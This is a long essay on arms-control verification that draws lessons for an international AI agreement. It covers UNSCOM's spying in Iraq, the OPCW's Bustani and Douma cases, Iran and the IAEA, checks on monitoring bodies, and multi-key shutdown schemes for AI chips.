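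Both sides are partly right. The bombing broke the uranium records, and Iran's refusal has kept anyone from repairing them. Whether other states will become less willing to admit inspectors depends on whether a good report still makes an attack less likely. Suppose a government puts its yearly risk of attack at 5 per cent if inspectors come and are satisfied, 20 per cent if they come and report a breach, and 15 per cent if it keeps them out. Letting them in is safer unless the government thinks an adverse report is more than two-thirds likely. But if it expects its enemies to ignore a good report, the 5 per cent rises to 15, and admitting inspectors can never make it safer. Iran did not have a good report when Israel attacked, so its case does not show how much protection one would have given.

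### Options for an AI agreement

An AI agreement could define its breaches more precisely than the nuclear treaties do. After half a century of inspections, the IAEA and its members still lack a common understanding of "diversion" and "non-compliance", and VCDNP recommends that they settle on one. For a data centre, the parties could list in advance what counts as a breach, such as training above the limit, an unregistered cluster, a disconnected network tap, or missing or late logs.

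The last two would be breaches of procedure, and the parties would have to decide what to infer from them. Baker and colleagues mention that they could presume an uncooperative party is hiding a violation, or treat the lack of cooperation as an offence in its own right. Iraq's case supports the second option. A fixed, moderate penalty for a missing log gives operators a reason to keep good records, and nobody has to claim that the log would have shown a secret training run.

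Baker and colleagues also set out a ladder of responses to ambiguous findings. Each step should require stronger evidence than the one below it, because it does more harm if the suspect is innocent. If wrongly taking a step does C units of harm, and wrongly failing to take it does 100, the step is worthwhile when the probability of guilt exceeds C / (C + 100). The harm figures in the table are invented, and the full penalty was not part of the original ladder.

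| Response | Cost if the suspect is innocent | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | 1 | 1% |
| Focus the investigation, for example by checking more records at the site | 4 | 4% |
| Use more intrusive checks, and in the end read the code | 25 | 20% |
| Switch off the chips while investigating | 50 | 33% |
| Impose a full penalty | 200 | 67% |

If the test described earlier raises one alarm, the chance that the accused party is guilty is 4.5 per cent, which would justify questions and a closer look but nothing more. A second, independent alarm would justify the full range of escalating responses.

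A patient violator could exploit such thresholds by keeping every incident doubtful. If five separate incidents each have a 30 per cent chance of being real, no single one justifies switching off the chips, but the chance that at least one is real is 83 per cent. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases. Some innocent parties would be penalised, and the 83 per cent figure would be wrong if all five incidents had the same harmless cause, such as a faulty batch of sensors.

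Deadlines matter more for AI than for chemicals. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' commentary on a draft AI treaty, shortens the chemical treaty's ten-day deadline for clarification to five days and says even this may be too long. At the processing rate used in earlier sections, a site with 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest proposed threshold for a ban, 10^24 FLOP, in a day and a half. It would complete more than three times that amount in five days, and about 40 times in 60 days, when a dispute under the chemical treaty could reach a special session.

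An inquiry as slow as the first one into Iran would be useless. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after 32 months developers could do with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP what had taken 10^27 when the inquiry began. The early steps therefore have to be automatic, with the operator preserving all records at once and inspectors increasing their checks without waiting for a vote. A small technical panel could order a pause, which would lapse after a week or two unless a political body renewed it. Very short deadlines also have a drawback, since an honest operator may need more than a day to explain an odd reading from thousands of chips.

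The parties could also limit the use of vetoes. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's friends on the Council could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. But this did not restore inspections. Rauf records that Iran then stopped cooperating except at two sites, and declared in October that the sanctions had ended.

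Between the United States and China, outside sanctions would probably matter less than what each could do to the other. Either could answer a breach by resuming the work it had given up, which would punish the violator but also end the restraint. Plan A, the proposal for joint control of AI chips, relies on a harsher threat. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, each side's newest computers would be where the other could reach them, so a government that broke the deal would lose the hardware it hoped to win with. The essay objects that somebody still has to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a secret project. In several of Plan A's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works but the officials in charge explain the alarm away.

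## How monitoring bodies have been misused

Governments that keep inspectors out often accuse them of spying. Iraq said this throughout the 1990s about UNSCOM, the UN commission that was disarming it, and American officials eventually confirmed part of the accusation. Complaints against the chemical and nuclear inspectorates concern other kinds of misuse, and the evidence for those complaints is more mixed.

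### Why UNSCOM relied on intelligence agencies

The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 for a job most people expected to take about a year, and gave it no regular budget. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by the body that replaced it, governments lent and paid for almost all its staff and supplied most of its equipment. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, adds that UNSCOM had no means of checking the experts governments sent. Some came from intelligence agencies, because few other people could interpret photographs from a spy plane. Russia sent a senior KGB officer, according to *Time*.

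The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who became a chief inspector, found the CIA's analysis of the plane's photographs disappointing, so he took the photographs to Israel with his superiors' permission. Israeli analysts told him what they knew about the buildings in exchange for seeing the American photographs. Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) quotes David Kay, another former inspector, calling such cooperation "a bargain with the devil", although he doubted he would have found anything without it.

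After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, UNSCOM wanted to eavesdrop on the troops who hid Iraq's weapons. The same troops guarded Saddam, so their messages could also reveal how to reach him. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, approved the eavesdropping in 1996 and told Security Council members about this side effect in early 1997.

### Two eavesdropping operations

In the operation that Ekeus approved, inspectors carried commercial scanners and recorders around Iraq and sent the tapes to Britain, Israel and the United States. The inspectors recorded officials warning weapons sites that they were coming, but the tapes were translated too late to help with those visits. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic devices that sent intercepted signals by satellite to its National Security Agency. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence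 Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that Washington let only two people at UNSCOM see the results: Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer.

American officials said they gave UNSCOM everything relevant to its work. They kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Saddam, though they said it had been of little use. UNSCOM could not check whether it had received everything relevant, and its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans invited them to look at the raw material. Ritter says UNSCOM had not received a single briefing by the time he resigned that August, but American officials say they cut off only him. In *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), Ritter also recalls an Australian specialist in Baghdad who worried that the operation was collecting far more than UNSCOM needed.

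The other operation was secret even from UNSCOM's leaders. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and until 1996 inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes. The United States then built a chain of radio relays to send the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reports that the technicians on the project were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the relays to intercept Iraqi military communications. Most of the intercepted messages had nothing to do with banned weapons, and one inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in an army corps's troop rotations.

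Unnamed officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely and the stakes in Iraq high. They also wanted a source of information that did not depend on a multinational body. The CIA told Duelfer about the operation so that he could keep UNSCOM's staff from interfering. In a United Nations oral history, Duelfer recalls that he could offer Ekeus an easy connection to parts of the American government, which evidently used him as a connection to UNSCOM as well.

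The officials' calculation left out most of the potential harm, because other countries would bear it. Suppose the intercepts were worth 10 units to the United States, and exposure would do 100 units of damage to arms control, of which the United States would suffer 20. With a 30 per cent chance of exposure, the United States would suffer 6 units of damage on average, so the operation would look worthwhile. The average damage to all countries together would be 30 units, three times the gain.

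Exposure was also more likely than the officials thought. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and reported that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters. British intelligence intercepted that report and asked the National Security Agency about it in May 1997, almost two years before newspapers reported the story.

### Denials and admissions

*US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) published some of the first details of the radio operation on 6 January 1999. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone, and a State Department spokesman denied that the United States had worked with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) points out that this wording did not rule out collecting such information while looking for weapons. The next day officials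 confirmed the operation. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, they argued that UN resolutions asked members to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same units to guard its weapons and its leader.

Officials never confirmed the hidden antennas. In January a senior official had said that the United States put nobody on UN teams as its agent, but after Gellman's report in March, government spokesmen declined to repeat any categorical denial. Ekeus at first doubted the report, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart and should have found the antennas. In a Frontline documentary broadcast in April, he called the operation "a fatal lack of judgment".

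According to CBS News, Ritter also alleged that a UN team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and may have organised it, but he did not provide proof of everything he alleged. Vest and Madsen note that newspapers disagreed about which American agency had done what.

### The air strikes of December 1998

Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and all monitoring in October, then let the inspectors back in November under threat of attack. On 15 December Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, although the IAEA said it had received enough cooperation to do its own work. American and British forces began bombing the next day. Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq* reports that the two governments had ordered the attack on 13 December, two days before Butler's report. Russian, Chinese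 and UN officials suggested that Butler had worked with Washington, which he denied. The timing of the order shows that Washington expected a bad report, but it doesn't show that Butler wrote the report to suit Washington.

The target list suggests that inspection data helped the bombers. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) mentions the suspicion, and the defence analyst William Arkin published details in The Washington Post on the same day. Of 100 targets, he counted 49 that belonged to the regime, including Saddam's sleeping quarters and the barracks of particular guard battalions, and only 13 connected with banned weapons or missiles. Arkin, who had contact with almost a dozen officers and analysts familiar with the planning, wrote that UNSCOM's folders on buildings to inspect had become the basis for the targeting folders.

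Ritter says that the Americans hit a barracks in Tikrit that only his team could have known about. Butler strongly doubted this, because the Pentagon had many other sources. Officials conceded to Time that the intercepts could provide details on possible targets, but called the help modest. Inspection data probably contributed to the targeting, though nobody outside the US government can say how much.

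A government could gather intelligence from inspections without a hidden antenna by questioning its inspectors. Ekeus told Lynch that inspectors had signed a contract never to reveal their data to their governments. But the senior American official who denied placing agents on UN teams also said that the government had questioned its inspectors afterwards. An inspector who walks through a barracks remembers the layout, and UNSCOM had no way to enforce the contract once that inspector went home.

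| Claim | Who supports it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM listened to Saddam's security units | UNSCOM's leaders and US officials | Established |
| Washington kept intercepts unrelated to weapons | US officials | Established; they called this a by-product |
| Americans hid antennas in UNSCOM's relays | Unnamed officials and documents, according to Gellman | Strong, but never officially confirmed |
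| Inspection data helped choose bombing targets | Ritter and Arkin | Probable; extent unknown |
| CIA officers used a UN team to help a coup | Ritter | Unproven |
| Butler shaped his report for Washington | Russian, Chinese and UN officials | Unproven |

UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and inspectors did not work there again for almost four years. The spying was only part of the reason, since Iraq had obstructed inspections for years and halted them before the revelations. But the revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM's supporters to defend it. Russia wanted to abolish it, and Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term.

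### How UNMOVIC was different

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix. UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002) lists the UN's employment of its staff as one difference from UNSCOM, and UNMOVIC's later review describes several more.

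| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Governments lent and paid most of them | UN contracts; a trained reserve from more than 50 countries |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets; 0.8 per cent of Iraqi oil sales from 1996 | A share of oil sales from the start |
| Equipment | Mostly on loan | Mostly its own |
| Satellite pictures | Almost all from governments | Commercial purchases, plus some from governments |
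| Training | Three days for chief inspectors | Several weeks for everyone |
| Intelligence | Exchanges with supplying countries | One office receives it; nothing goes back |

Money alone would not have solved the problem. When the United States took over UNSCOM's eavesdropping in 1998, the commission already had a share of Iraq's oil revenue but still lacked its own experts and technology.

Blix explained UNMOVIC's rules for handling intelligence in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*. Only he and one specialist would see everything that governments supplied, and the suppliers would decide whether inspectors could use it. UNMOVIC could tell governments what it wanted to know, but it would not trade information. He said that if he found staff who also worked for another agency, he would "throw them out".

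Critics thought these rules would weaken inspections. In The New York Times (2002), Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz argued that intelligence agencies would have little reason to help a body that gave them nothing back, and that most of the new inspectors had little experience in Iraq. The Department of Defense's *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC* predicted that having less American and British influence would make the new body more acceptable to other countries but less effective. The United States Institute of Peace's *Disarming Iraq* quotes Kay asking how about a hundred inspectors could do more than UNSCOM had done with greater resources. UNMOVIC's own review accepts that the one-way rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing intelligence.

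UNMOVIC nevertheless carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months, and its cautious findings in 2003 proved more accurate than the US government's claims. This does not fully answer the critics, because Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles, so nobody learned whether UNMOVIC could have found a well-hidden one.

The new rules also could not stop governments from spying on UNMOVIC from outside. A member state supplied the encryption for UNMOVIC's messages, which was meant mainly to keep Iraq from reading them. Protection against the most capable codebreakers seemed less essential. Blix later said he suspected that the Americans had bugged his office and home, though he had no proof.

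### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the OPCW. Its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000. Early in 2002 the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget, demanded that he leave. It accused him of mismanaging money, demoralising staff and pursuing ill-considered initiatives. Bustani said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, because Iraq's membership would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the argument for war.

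An American motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council. The United States then secured a special conference of all members, which removed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, the motion easily won the two-thirds majority it needed, although fewer than half of the countries taking part voted for it.

Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful. It found that he had received no procedural protection, and warned that officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if governments could dismiss them at will. It awarded him his salary for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages.

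The ruling established that the removal was improper, but not that Iraq was the motive. Bustani's account fits the timing, but American officials have always said they objected to his management. The judgment also came too late to protect the organisation's independence. By then, Bustani's successor had been in office for a year and the Iraq war had begun. The OPCW had to pay the damages.

### The Douma report

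An attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 killed dozens of people, and investigators found two gas cylinders at buildings there. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding team reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

Leaked documents then showed that some inspectors disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had examined the cylinders, concluded that they were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. A second inspector had complained in June 2018 that managers had misleadingly rewritten a draft report, overstating the chemical evidence and leaving out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms matched chlorine. The dissenters and their supporters saw this as suppression under Western pressure.

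The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, replied that Henderson's assessment dealt with who was responsible, which was outside the team's mandate, and that the organisation had kept it for the investigators who would later assign blame. An inquiry into the leaks reported in February 2020 that Henderson had played only a supporting role. The second inspector had left in August 2018, before the team did most of its analysis. Arias said that the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

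In January 2023 the OPCW's attribution team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. The team had considered and rejected the possibility that somebody staged the scene. After Assad's government fell, medical workers who had publicly denied the attack told journalists that Syrian officials had forced them to.

These later findings make the dissenters' explanation much less likely, but they do not show that managers handled the disagreement well. The 2020 inquiry looked into breaches of confidentiality, not the scientific dispute. Diplomats made the dispute more political in October 2020, when Russia invited Bustani to speak about it at the Security Council and Western members voted to stop him. The public evidence shows that managers overruled some inspectors, which any organisation must sometimes do, but it does not show that they did so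 to please a government.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

In June 2025 Iran said it had captured a large collection of Israeli files. Iranian media reported that the files showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel later killed, and that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had coordinated with Israeli officials. After Israel attacked Iran that month, Iranian politicians accused the agency of helping Israel choose targets. Grossi rejected the accusations. Blix notes that the IAEA's agreements oblige it to keep inspected states' information confidential, and that UNMOVIC had no such agreement with Iraq.

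No public evidence from outside Iran confirms the files or their supposed meaning. Israel also had other sources. Its agents stole much of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and some scientists' names were public. The Security Council named Fereydoun Abbasi in a sanctions list in 2007, three years before a bomb wounded him and 18 years before Israel killed him. Israel is also a member of the agency, so it can read the reports on Iran that go to member states.

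This means Israel did not need a leak, but that does not prove there was none. Information could also have helped Israel's planners without anyone at the agency breaking a rule. The evidence of a leak to Iran is better. Grossi said in June 2025 that Iranian authorities had held confidential agency documents some years earlier.

### Unequal burdens

A treaty can treat countries unequally even if every inspector behaves perfectly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, obliges only the states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection, and nobody checks the five recognised nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament. Supporters can defend exempting those five because inspectors look for secret bomb programmes and the five have bombs openly, but this does not explain why their disarmament promise goes unchecked. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and built nuclear weapons. In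 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their usual restrictions, so refusing inspection did not keep it out of nuclear trade permanently.

In 2026 a team at an AI safety hackathon scored the texts of 128 arms-control agreements for access (the power to inspect), burden (the duty to report and comply) and recourse (the means to contest a finding). Agreements that gave more access usually imposed more burden too, but recourse lagged behind. Few agreements gave strong inspection powers. Two-party agreements tended to have more inspection and heavier duties than those with many members, which offered more consultation.

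The link between access and burden is partly true by definition, because one party's right to inspect is another party's duty to admit inspectors. Scores for recourse are hard to interpret because a treaty's text does not show everything a government can do. In a two-party treaty, for example, a government that disputes a finding can restrict the other side's inspections even if the text provides no appeal. Negotiators also copy earlier treaties, so the 128 texts provide fewer than 128 independent cases.

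The texts also don't show who bears the burden in practice. The coding makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty look almost mild, even though it divides its members so sharply. The study therefore supports the modest claim that treaty drafters have provided for inspection more readily than for appeals. It cannot show that weak appeal rights lead to abuse, or that inspection itself concentrates power. The team worries that a global AI inspectorate might let most countries file complaints while the few with the most chips kept the real power to inspect. Negotiators could check a draft treaty for this problem by listing who may inspect whom and who may challenge the result.

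### Six kinds of misuse

The clearest case of espionage is UNSCOM's relays, and the clearest case of political capture is Bustani's dismissal. Biased selection of targets is harder to prove. Suppose an intelligence agency knows of ten suspicious sites, five in hostile countries and five in friendly ones, and reports only the five in hostile countries. Each inspection would be justified, but the selection would be unfair, and the inspectors would not know about the other five sites.

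Leaks can help the inspected state too. UNSCOM officials told Crossette that Iraq had received advance warnings of early inspections, apparently from Russians, until the commission found the leaks and changed its procedures.

Governments can also press inspectors to be too lenient. In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, agreed that inspectors would have to announce their visits to Iraq's "presidential sites" and bring diplomats along. Some of these sites were big enough to contain factories. That August Butler called off a surprise inspection of the ruling party's headquarters, saying that such operations would have failed and done political harm. Ritter resigned. Kay accused the American government of publicly demanding aggressive inspections while privately asking UNSCOM not to provoke a crisis. Later, de Messieres reports, some Security Council members tried to placate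 Iraq by pressing Blix not to hire experienced arms-control specialists. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether an inspection was called off out of leniency or prudence.

| Misuse | Example | Weakness that permitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Hidden antennas in Iraq, as reported | Foreign technicians controlled equipment that UNSCOM could not check |
| Political capture | Bustani's removal | A major contributor could force a vote, and the director had no procedural protection |
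| Biased selection of targets | A risk wherever inspectors depend on national tips | A few governments supply most leads and can withhold others |
| Leaks | Warnings to Iraq before inspections | Staff on loan knew the plans and had loyalties elsewhere |
| Suppression of dissent | Alleged over Douma, not established | No independent procedure for judging scientific disagreements |
| Undue leniency | Special rules for Iraq's presidential sites | Political leaders feared the crisis that a refusal or a finding would cause |

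## Designing checks on the monitoring body

A supervisor appointed to prevent misuse by inspectors may also need watching, as may the supervisor's own supervisor, and no organisation can pay for an endless chain of them. Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, proposes arranging the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Three guards are then enough for each to be watched by another.

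Having guards watch each other in a circle works only if being watched keeps them honest. UNSCOM's inspectors did not notice the antennas that technicians working alongside them reportedly hid in its equipment. Guards can also collude. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Suppose three guards can steal 30 units and split them equally, while a guard who reports the theft gets a reward of 8 units instead. Each share is 10 units, so all three stay quiet. If a fourth guard must be included in the split, each share falls to 7.5 units, and each guard would do better by reporting.

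Hurwicz leaves out the case of a dominant guard. If one guard pays the others 12 units a year and can stop paying, none of them will report that guard for a reward of 8. Adding more guards doesn't help if the dominant guard pays them too.

The chain of supervisors can also end with voters, who can remove officials who tolerate corruption, or with officials who benefit from exposing it. Senior judicial officials ended the bribery scheme by setting up a sting that advanced their own careers. An international inspectorate has no electorate, so its officials answer mainly to the governments they inspect. The chain can also end with a device that needs no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Verification uses seals and optical splitters in a similar way. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers data centres whose hardware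 and code both sides verify, so that neither has to trust a single inspector.

### Who should inspect

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses a database from Uppsala University to sort 99 inspection mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements by who carries out the inspections. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, the members inspect each other under 53 per cent of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspects under 26 per cent, and an existing outside body inspects under 21 per cent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to coordination. Forty countries form 780 pairs, too many for each pair to negotiate its own visits.

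Treaty bodies and outside bodies also conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters when one party accuses another. That is plausible, but the evidence is only 13 treaty provisions, which governments may never use. Two-party treaties with a yearly quota of visits may also need challenges less.

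| Who inspects | What this guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | An international official who hides or softens a finding | Inspectors may spy for their government, and poor countries may be unable to inspect at all |
| A body created by the treaty | A rival's biased findings; unequal ability to inspect | Large contributors can put pressure on its staff and budget |
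| An existing outside body | Parties designing a weak inspectorate to suit themselves | It may lack the right experts, and it brings its own members' quarrels |

For early AI agreements, Chennery and colleagues recommend direct bilateral government oversight of AI laboratories while countries prepare an international inspectorate. That would suit a US-Chinese deal, but other countries would have little protection from the two governments.

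### Rules for inspectors

A narrow mandate stops inspectors from turning a visit into a general search. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections only to settle questions about possible violations. But a narrow mandate may also force inspectors to ignore something important, as the first OPCW teams in Syria had to ignore who was responsible for attacks.

Inspectors can also collect less information. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the agency may require only the minimum information it needs, and information barriers apply the same principle to measurements. Nobody can leak uncollected data or use it to choose bombing targets. But analysts may later need information that seemed irrelevant, such as the invoices for Iraq's growth medium.

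Mixed teams make it harder for one government to use a visit for its own purposes. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory, people from both the observing and the observed country flew on the aircraft, and other members could obtain the photographs. But mixed teams can also expose secrets to more people. If each inspector has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking what they see, the chance of a leak is about 4 per cent with two inspectors and 11 per cent with six.

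A right to refuse named inspectors helps a country keep out suspected spies. The IAEA needs a country's agreement before it assigns an inspector to that country. In September 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits such obstruction by requiring members to strike names off the list of inspectors before they receive notice of an inspection.

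Confidentiality rules need penalties, which UNSCOM could not impose. Officials of international bodies usually have legal immunity, but the OPCW's director-general can waive it after a serious breach so that a national court can try the offender. The threat of prosecution can also silence an inspector who wants to expose wrongdoing, so the rules need an exception for reports to an independent investigator.

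Staffing also affects independence. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which makes it harder for officials to build lasting personal power but also forces out experienced people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate that could not match those salaries might have to borrow engineers from companies and governments, as UNSCOM did.

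### Correcting mistakes and ending powers

External auditors can look for misuse that managers miss or hide. The IAEA has an external auditor, normally a member country's audit office, which examines its accounts and management. An AI inspectorate could also let auditors open inspection files. If six of a year's 200 files contained abuses, an audit of 40 random files would have a 74 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The auditors would also see secrets, and would need skills that ordinary accountants lack.

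Dissenting inspectors need a way to put their views on record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews. A similar procedure might have settled the dispute over Douma before documents leaked. This would make dissent harder to suppress, but an accused government could cite any dissent, however weak, as proof of innocence.

Appeals protect governments and officials from unfair decisions. José Bustani won his case against the OPCW over his dismissal, but too late to get his job back. Governments have less protection. The IAEA's model agreement allows arbitration of many disputes, but not of the board's findings that the agency cannot rule out diversion, which a government would most want to contest. Wider appeal rights would let violators gain time, so monitoring should continue while a panel hears the case.

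If the inspectors who report a violation also judge it and impose the punishment, they can invent a violation to justify action they already want to take. The nuclear and chemical treaties prevent this by giving the tasks to separate bodies, though this causes delay and sometimes paralysis, as it did over Syria.

An expiry date keeps a temporary power from becoming permanent by default, and a right of exit gives members some leverage over a body that abuses them. But expiry dates also ended New START and the joint UN-OPCW investigation in Syria, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A safer arrangement keeps the limits on the technology in force and lets only the most intrusive monitoring powers lapse unless members renew them. The agreement could also require a departing member to accept monitoring throughout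 a long notice period.

### Who can switch off the chips

A dishonest inspector with a camera can steal secrets, but someone who can switch off AI chips remotely can disrupt every business and public service that relies on them. Merely threatening to do so could win concessions on trade or territory. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in registered data centres at any time. Cruder kill switches might be needed until the cryptographic software was ready.

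A critique on LessWrong, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, objects that each government would put its economy at its main rival's mercy. A country that depended less on AI chips might gain by provoking a shutdown on both sides. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger because radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous.

Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce this risk. Cryptographers can divide a secret key among five holders so that any three can reconstruct it. For example, the secret 7 can be hidden in the curve y = 7 + 2x + 3x². The holders each receive one of the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three points determine the curve and so the secret, but two points are compatible with any secret. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing.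 However, whoever reconstructs the key can use it again, so it is safer to give each holder a separate key and build chips that obey only an order with three valid signatures.

If a shutdown needs k of n keys, k holders must collude to misuse it, and n − k + 1 can block it. With three of five keys, it takes three holders to do either. The last two columns of the table assume that each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of joining in misuse and a 10 per cent chance of failing to respond in a real emergency.

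| Keys needed | Holders needed to misuse it | Holders needed to block it | Chance of misuse | Chance of failure in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Plan A's arrangement is the first row. A three-of-five rule looks much better, but only if the holders are independent. If three belong to one alliance, that alliance's leading government may in effect control the switch alone. The United States and China would probably also resist any scheme in which other countries could outvote them. Giving each a veto would satisfy them, but then neither could stop the other in an emergency.

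If chips run only while they hold a current licence, the signature holders can shut them down by blocking a renewal. Two holders can stop every chip by refusing to sign if renewal takes four of five signatures, and one holder can if it takes all five. None of these schemes helps if the chip's designer has left a secret way around the signatures, or if a hacker finds one.

### Preventive surveillance and permanent tyranny

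Checks like these make monitoring slower and less thorough, which could be disastrous if some future technology were dangerous enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that we may invent a technology that will very probably devastate civilisation unless governments become much better at preventing its use. If a discovery let any individual destroy a city, even one willing person in a million would be too many, and the threat of punishment would not deter them all.

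In that case, he argues, states might have to watch everybody closely enough to intervene before an attack. He imagines requiring everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software would check the recordings and pass them to officials if anything looked suspicious. Governments could not build such a system within days of a dangerous discovery, so he considers building it early and leaving most of it switched off. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what general protection against such technologies would require.

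Bostrom acknowledges that a despotic government could use the system to protect itself from rebellion, and he does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Suppose the system cut the chance of catastrophe this century by six percentage points and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by four. It would be worth building unless tyranny were more than one and a half times as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well. A tyranny could also remove the safeguards against it by replacing the judges or rewriting the rules. Bostrom suggests designing the system to require approval from several independent parties, but they would have to remain independent for as long as it existed.

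His case for watching everyone applies to dangerous individuals. Where governments are the danger, he wants stronger international institutions and thinks domestic surveillance could even make conflict worse. An agreement on large data centres would not require watching the whole population. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The comparison seems fair as long as dangerous training takes expensive, specialised chips.

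It may not stay fair. If training keeps becoming three times as efficient each year, in five years work that now takes 16 H100s would take about 7 per cent of one H100, which a good gaming computer could supply. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of MIRI's draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. This is one reason they want to restrict research. But enforcing a research ban would still require surveillance of researchers, a smaller group than computer owners.

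### MIRI's agency and Plan A's regulators

The MIRI draft would create a central agency, the Coalition Technical Body, controlled by an Executive Council. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, has no single global regulator. Daniel Kokotajlo explains in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing.

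| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China at first, by consensus; each can veto the agency's decisions | National regulators; governments bargain over disagreements |
| Who checks | The agency, alongside separate American and Chinese verification efforts | Each side audits the other's data centres |
| What they share | The agency passes everything it receives to both governments | Companies publish their research; customers' data stay private |
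| Other countries | May join the council if invited | Observers with little say, but a share of the benefits |
| Power to stop AI work | The agency can pause monitored training; members can sabotage, seize or bomb facilities as a last resort | Either power can halt chips; new data centres face destruction if the deal collapses |

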